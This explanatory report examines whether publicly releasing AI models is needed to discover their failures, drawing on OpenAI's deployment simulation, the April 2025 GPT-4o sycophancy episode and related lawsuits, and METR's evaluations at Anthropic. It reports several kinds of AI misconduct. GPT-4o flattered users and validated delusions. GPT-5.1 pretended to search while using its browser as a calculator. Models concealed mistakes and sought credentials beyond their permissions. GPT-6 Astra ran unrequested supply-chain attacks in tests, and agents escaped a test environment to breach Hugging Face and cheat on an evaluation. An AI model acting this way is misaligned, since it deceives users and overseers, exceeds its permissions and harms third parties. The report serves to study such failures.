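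It is even harder to produce realistic examples of a rare failure, which developers need in order to understand what it looks like. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to collect genuine examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. They then compared methods for producing such examples with less computation. Instructing the model to misbehave took little computation but gave unrepresentative examples. Further training on genuine examples worked better, but finding those examples first took a great deal of computation. No method produced representative examples with little computation. The methods did even worse on two behaviours closer to what developers worry about: encouraging a user to commit suicide and claiming to have a physical body.

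All of these methods need somebody to define the failure first. They can estimate how often a model will give instructions for making chlorine gas because a researcher thought to ask about it. Much of the case for public release concerns failures that nobody thought of, and forecasting helps little with those.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation tries to find unforeseen failures before release by testing a new model on messages the public has already sent. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counted instances of known kinds. After release, the researchers made the same counts on real traffic and compared them with the simulation's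 predictions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those behaviours, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the existing test 54 percent, barely better than chance. The simulation's estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically appear as about 7 or 15.

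The simulated conversations also resembled real use closely enough that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a failure the researchers call calculator hacking. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. When they ran the simulation retrospectively, they found that the audit would have caught it before launch, so finding this unforeseen failure would not have required releasing the new model to the public. But this is a single, fairly common failure, and failures are easier to find in hindsight than in advance.

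The method's worst error was also on calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Overall, the GPT-5.4 estimates did no better than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation's advantage came from behaviours whose rates had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. All these results come from OpenAI's analysis of its own private data, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

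OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, about 18 billion messages a week, a failure at that rate would occur about 90,000 times a week. The study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, which may well have removed some of the most sensitive conversations. Because the new model writes only one reply, the simulation also can't show how a person and a model influence each other over weeks.

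The simulation also cannot show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. Within the GPT-5 series, this limitation mattered surprisingly little. Williams and colleagues found that most of their large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But these models were successive versions of one chatbot, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

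Agents are a harder case because their behaviour depends on files, websites and programs that keep changing. The researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second model imitate the responses of the software tools. When the second model had access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time, among other aids, another model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. Because the sessions came from employees, this part of the method needed no public users.

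The main method works because OpenAI could keep conversations from models it had already released, which supports the company's view that each release can make the next one safer. But the method also weakens the argument for releasing a new model to discover its more common faults, since old conversations can reveal many of them before release.

A developer may not need a huge user base to collect those conversations, either. Sheahan and Carroll tried the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 times with WildChat, compared with 1.75 times with recent OpenAI data, a modest loss for a dataset at least two years out of date. The approach worked much worse for failures involving agents, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than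 for other failures. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so recent traffic from a real product is harder to replace for agents.

### User feedback as a training signal

Users also affect later models when developers train on their reactions through reinforcement learning. This training rewards answers according to a score, which usually combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets, and a change in one can weaken the effect of another.

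OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback contributed to the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

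A trial with a small number of users did not correct the mistake because it had the same bias as the training. It mostly measured whether users liked the new model, and they did. More users would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of what people liked, but no better information about whether the answers were good for them. In terms of the earlier example, the reporting rate for this kind of failure can be worse than zero, because users who encounter the fault may send the developer praise.

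User preferences can shape a model even when the developer never collects ratings. People publish the AI answers they like, and developers later train new models on text from the web. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) call this cycle of release, selection and retraining "iterative deployment". They prove that training only on the selected answers is a form of reinforcement learning in which only those answers earn a reward. Nobody writes that reward down, so it is hard to inspect, and the researchers warn that it could work against a model's safety training.

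Their experiment shows how strong the effect can be. They gave a small model 1,000 problems in each of three planning domains, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, kept the correct solutions, and trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many problems as before in two of the domains and about five times as many in the third. The experiment did not test safety, and the solutions were selected by a computer program that could verify whether each plan worked. People who keep and share a chatbot's medical or legal advice often can't verify it, so the next model may learn to produce advice that sounds right to people who don't know the answer.

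## What failures has public release revealed, and how quickly?

OpenAI's own review let through a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, and the public noticed the fault within two days of its full release. The failure is unusually well documented. OpenAI published an account of its mistakes, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The record also shows a harm that was discovered much more slowly. Some people became delusional or suicidal over months of conversation with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many users showed such signs until October 2025.

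### The update of April 2025

OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to a small number of users and comparing their responses. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

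OpenAI's other tests found no serious problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, with some checks on subjects such as suicide and health, and the tests of general behaviour had good results. None of these tests measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model at length to judge how it behaves, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them warned that this model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its good scores and released it.

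OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during testing before launch, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the problem fairly precisely before launch, and the public only confirmed it.

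The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a review by four former US government technologists, collects more worrying examples. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth.

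By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes a suggestion by the researcher John Schulman that helps explain the risk of training on users' own ratings, as OpenAI had done for this update. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Another reader would have less reason to enjoy the compliments.

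### Did OpenAI need the whole public to find it?

This episode supports the case for public release because the public took only a weekend to expose a fault that every formal test had missed. OpenAI then changed its procedures as well as the model. The new procedures, which should benefit later models, include sycophancy tests before launch and a promise to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results look good.

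But OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy, although its own published rules for model behaviour told its models not to be sycophantic and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had also overruled testers who noticed something wrong. The case is therefore weak evidence that only the public could have found the fault.

The A/B test put the faulty model in front of real users, as a limited release would, and they liked it, which weakens the case that a small trial can replace a public launch. But the trial mainly counted ratings, preferences and return visits, while the public could say what was wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was OpenAI's "most vocal users" who hated HH. Most people may have gone on liking it. If so, the full release exposed the problem by reaching enough people who recognised flattery and were willing to embarrass the company, rather than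 by changing the average opinion. A small trial that collected written comments could perhaps have reached some of them too, and OpenAI has since said it will sometimes add an opt-in test phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, thinks the decision to launch was an understandable mistake. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good, and says researchers are trained to trust measurements over a feeling that something is wrong. He rejects the theory, which he says is common among respected people in AI, that OpenAI wanted a flattering model and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He says the people who train models' behaviour don't think about user retention at all.

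Hill and Valentino-DeVries make that harder to accept as a full defence. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and that HH did well on it. Both accounts could be true, because the company could have ended up choosing the candidate that increased retention even if the engineers who trained the candidates didn't care about it.

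The rollback also fixed less of the sycophancy than it seemed to. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, and described its responses as "more balanced". Yet GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Public complaints led OpenAI to remove the worst flattery in less than a week, but a milder, still sycophantic GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

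### Harms that built up over months

OpenAI had signs of a deeper problem before HH existed. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders got a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. These users didn't realize they were describing a failure. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it.

The company could not tell how common such conversations were because its investigators were not yet searching ChatGPT traffic for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

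This was probably foreseeable. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 to Replika, an app that let people create AI friends, and many Replika users fell in love with them. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together. Krueger told the reporters that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

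This counts against the knowledge claim in a way that a missed test does not, because early public use, through another company's app, had revealed the risk two years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI responded by restricting what its business customers could build. It then launched ChatGPT, which people came to use as a friend, without a system for noticing when such use went wrong.

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional well-being in 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use the chatbot every day for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. ChatGPT may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use it more. Still, the researchers found the pattern in a planned study of about a thousand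 people, far fewer than the number who used ChatGPT.

Journalists and families revealed the worst cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that the company published a post about its safeguards the same day. In that post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that it had sometimes failed to block content because its automated filter underestimated the severity, and that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations.

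The flattery that amused people lasted five days, but about five months passed between the strange emails in March and August, when GPT-5, a safer model, became the default. The people harmed by the delay were often in a poor position to report the harm.

### How many users were in distress?

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of three kinds of trouble. It also published measurements of how much an update to GPT-5 that month had improved ChatGPT's replies. The table gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on the 800 million weekly users that the company reported that month.

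| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fall in poor replies in real traffic, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in poor replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in a hard automated test, earlier GPT-5 and updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
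| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

These figures count signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and the groups overlap. They also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, because among hundreds of millions of people, many will be suicidal or psychotic in any week whatever software they use, and OpenAI offers no comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The company warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could change the numbers a lot, because a filter sensitive enough to find most of them also flags some harmless ones.

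Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, citing studies suggesting that 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That figure suggests that more people could be vulnerable to a flattering chatbot than the weekly count implies, although the two aren't directly comparable, because a person can be prone to delusions without having an emergency in a given week.

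Given these estimates, rarity also seems unlikely to explain the delay. If 0.15 percent of users show a sign of trouble, a random sample of 2,000 users has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. OpenAI needed someone to define the problem and read whole conversations looking for it, which it could have done with far fewer than 800 million users.

### Did the changes help?

OpenAI worked on the October update with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote example answers, rated replies and advised on what makes a good reply. The company also rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI measured a large improvement, but its size depends on the method. The clinicians found the smallest improvement in all three rows of the table. They compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version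 of GPT-5, so the columns are not strictly comparable. They also agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the gain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the new tests on emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A test made from one model's failures will tend to favour the next model, since even an equally flawed model would probably fail on somewhat different cases. The rise from 27 to 92 percent therefore does not show how much ordinary conversations improved.

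Some outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but could not recognise harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's former partners at MIT found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises but still weak when a user described feeling addicted to chatbots.

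The remaining weakness was therefore in long conversations, where much of the harm had occurred. OpenAI claimed in October that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It has since introduced "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, though it calls this "a difficult, long-term challenge".

All of these measurements concern what ChatGPT writes, so they don't show whether fewer users came to harm. Finding that out would require following people over time.

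A fix also helps only the people who receive it. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, was still using it that month. Her parents claim in a lawsuit, described in IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, that it devised a plan for her to stop her seizure medication and then dismissed her symptoms. The medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed the model. Nobody has proved that ChatGPT caused her death. But OpenAI responded that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. If so, the company had a better model available while she was using GPT-4o.

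### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Five people whose deaths led to such claims were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In early 2026 the California courts brought twelve cases together under a single judge in San Francisco. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December the coordinated group had 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

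OpenAI's liability depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which the parties were still disputing in December. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, while a service provider is usually liable only if it did something wrong. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families say its design, including the emphasis on emotional intimacy, is the defect. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) cites an earlier case in which a court treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features.

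A second case, in federal court, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI argued that the suit duplicated one in state court, but on 13 April 2026 a judge let both continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

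State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main accusation in the October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. The states also cite sycophancy as a way of making users dependent.

Lawsuits can't show how often ChatGPT does harm, because lawyers choose the most serious cases, and a complaint presents only one side. But lawsuits do show how one person's conversations developed over months, which OpenAI's percentages leave out. They may also produce documents that the company would not otherwise publish. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's reviewers asked what OpenAI had known about sycophancy before the April update, who had approved the release, and how the company had tested its corrections. They noted that OpenAI had published only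 high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

One of the newer lawsuits bears on whether the corrections worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family say that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, and that it romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert anyone. Those conversations took place five months after OpenAI's October update and more than a month after the company had removed GPT-4o. If the family's account is accurate, GPT-4o cannot fully explain these failures.

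### Misuse that monitoring found

People who deliberately misuse a model don't report it, so developers have to find misuse by monitoring. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company found in the first two years of selling access to GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the hundreds of actors it caught trying to misuse the model had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies.

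Some of OpenAI's precautions turned out to target the wrong risks. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because people running influence operations had traditionally written long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. It also found that academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it saw. It built its own filters for hate speech, self-harm and other prohibited content, then used them to clean the training data for later models.

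This is some of the best evidence for the knowledge claim, because OpenAI noticed an unexpected problem, corrected its approach and applied the correction in later work. But ChatGPT did not exist yet, and GPT-3 was not open to everyone for most of this period. GPT-3 began as a private test with a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much they could use it. The company did learn from outsiders, but under a fairly restricted release.

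OpenAI's account also leaves the size of the problem unknown, because the company can count only the actors it caught and chooses which cases to publish. The same limits apply to its later disclosure that hackers working for governments had used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The 2022 document is fairly open about this and includes the question of what kinds of incidents the company might still be failing to detect. Krueger and Steven Adler, who co-wrote it, had seen the trouble with Replika, yet it doesn't mention users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

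Detection does not always prevent harm, either. In June 2025 OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that some plaintiffs also allege that executives responsible for public relations overrode the safety team, a claim OpenAI disputes.

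OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, and in November 2026 it asked a federal judge to dismiss the suits. It told the court that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that in November 2025 the future attacker's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account five months before that drop, so the closure had not stopped the attacker from using ChatGPT.

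## Can limited release or outside testing find the same failures?

A smaller trial can sometimes replace a public launch. OpenAI learned much of what it knew about the misuse of GPT-3 while it was still choosing its customers, and it could probably have noticed users in distress by reading the conversations of a few thousand people. Small trials are good at finding failures that are common or that an expert knows how to look for, but bad at finding failures that depend on who the user is. Some serious risks also arise inside the company, where users would not see them even after a public launch.

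### What each substitute can find

The table compares public release with five alternatives. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and see much of what its own safety staff see.

| Method | Failures it finds well | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Dangerous answers and skills that somebody thought to look for | Unforeseen uses and harms that build up slowly |
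| Government institute | Hacking and weapons skills, including those that filters normally hide | Everyday faults and effects on vulnerable people |
| Embedded evaluators | Weak evidence behind a company's safety claims, and risks from its own use of a model | Harm to customers |
| Selected customers | Faults in real work, over weeks or months | Harm to children or people in crisis, and the methods of hidden attackers |
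| Internal use | AI agents that exceed their permissions or fail at long technical tasks | Misuse by outsiders and problems of non-technical users |
| Public release | Faults that depend on unusual people or requests | Harms that users don't recognise, and anything that happens only inside the company |

A red team or government institute can find a common failure in a few attempts, and it can test conditions that a developer would never offer the public. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. The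 rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 percent. At Astra's rate, ten runs would give a 97 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. The attacks were simulated, so the results don't show how often Astra would do the same in ordinary work.

A release to selected customers can produce enough conversations for rare failures to occur. Suppose a developer gives a model to 100 organisations, and 1,000 people in each have one conversation with it a day. After 30 days they will have had three million conversations, which gives a 95 percent chance of at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in a million conversations. The developer can also require customers by contract to report failures, which should raise the reporting rate well above the 1 percent assumed in the earlier example. But these 100,000 people all use the model at work, for employers the developer chose,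 so hardly any of them will be children, and few will tell a model they use for work that they hear voices.

Companies' internal use of AI is now also a very large trial. Scripps News reported that in September 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time, and used 6 to 12 percent of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. If each agent did ten separate tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have a 95 percent chance of happening at least once each day. This trial is useful because old chatbot conversations are a poor guide to how agents behave. But outsiders usually learn only what the company tells them. The same week, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the past six months. Its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, sought credentials they had no permission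 to use and uploaded files to the public internet.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Most of Anthropic's employees could use an early version of Claude Mythos by late February 2026. The company then gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work, but did not release the model to the general public until June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes his remark.

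METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined the early version of Mythos. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and it could say only that Mythos had reached at least 16 hours. METR needed harder tasks to improve the estimate, so more weeks of restricted access would not have helped.

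Some critics doubt that developers limit releases for safety. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, traces a routine of "scare, hype, release" back to GPT-2. Several of GPT-2's creators later founded Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily refute him, because a publicity campaign and a real precaution can both begin with a warning and end with a launch. His complaint is a good reason to give more weight to tests by people who don't work for the developer.

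OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. The company started with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A few days would be enough to catch something as obvious as the flattery of April 2025, but not a harm that takes months to develop. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking skills for longer. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This lets OpenAI learn from experts without giving everyone those abilities, but it also means that public use provides little evidence about Astra's most dangerous skill.

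Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted initial access, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Outsiders will learn what Argon's first users found only if Google or those users publish it, which is a general drawback of limited release. When ChatGPT praised the idea of a soggy cereal cafe, users could post the conversation, but a business customer may have agreed to keep a supplier's problems confidential.

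OpenAI stopped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model strayed outside its assigned scope too often. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December. In *AI #197*, Zvi found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and he continued to do most of his work with a competitor's model. That failure is less dangerous than the one in GPT-6.1, but a company's benchmarks can easily miss it, while a regular user can notice it within days.

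### Evaluators inside the company

The strongest evidence for outside evaluators comes from METR's work at Anthropic, where it found things that ordinary users could not see. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

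METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in that report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. The updated review also lists general impressions of the model from its public deployment among the evidence. This supports the knowledge claim, since public use helped outside experts judge a risk even though that risk had little to do with ordinary customers. But because the evidence came after the release, it could not have justified Anthropic's decision to release the model.

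METR got much deeper access later in the year. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed Anthropic employees and studied the company's data on training and computing power and its results for unreleased models. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version had put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

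In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Even widespread daily use by the public might not have revealed that.

The main weakness of the arrangement is that Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other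 companies how to go faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument, but it would justify secrecy about almost any finding on how AI speeds up research. METR did at least keep the right to say that Anthropic had redacted the report, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

METR is also not fully independent of the companies it studies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A company that dislikes a report could choose a different evaluator next time.

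METR's assessment was a temporary project, separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September. Anthropic said those evaluators would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to Zvi, OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluation too. Permanent access could let evaluators watch a model during training, when much of the trouble in 2026 started.

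### Accidents before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI has admitted this, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

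Anthropic disclosed similar accidents later that month. Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations themselves caused the harm, so more testing without better containment could have caused more.

Caution about public release would not have prevented any of these breaches, because they happened during testing. METR had warned about this kind of gap more than a year earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which observes that many companies' safety policies, and many outside evaluators, concentrated on testing models before public release. That approach suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but an AI agent with internet access can harm people who have never used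 it. Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) similarly argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

But years of public releases had not prevented the breaches either. OpenAI had learned a lot about how people misuse chatbots but much less about how to contain a large group of agents trying to pass a test.

### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

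METR's autumn report gives outsiders their best view of how the models Anthropic uses differ from the ones it sells. It covers three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. Model 2 was therefore still unreleased at least three months after its training ended.

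METR compared models using AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public didn't have.

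In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks that once the unreleased models are included, one can no longer claim that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old speed. He writes that the public models alone would have left room for that claim. The difference between the two headline figures, 1.7 and 1.9, is weaker evidence for his view than it looks, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's confidence interval. The shape of the trend matters more. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

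Employees reported a much larger difference. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

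In *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post, Jacob Brinton uses METR's chart to estimate the gap for each day from late February to late September. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. He puts the average gap at about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 if he allows for the period when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable. This average is Brinton's own calculation and was not published by METR. It also covers one company in a year when that company deliberately held back its strongest model, so it may not be typical of other developers.

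### Should a model face the public before it builds its successor?

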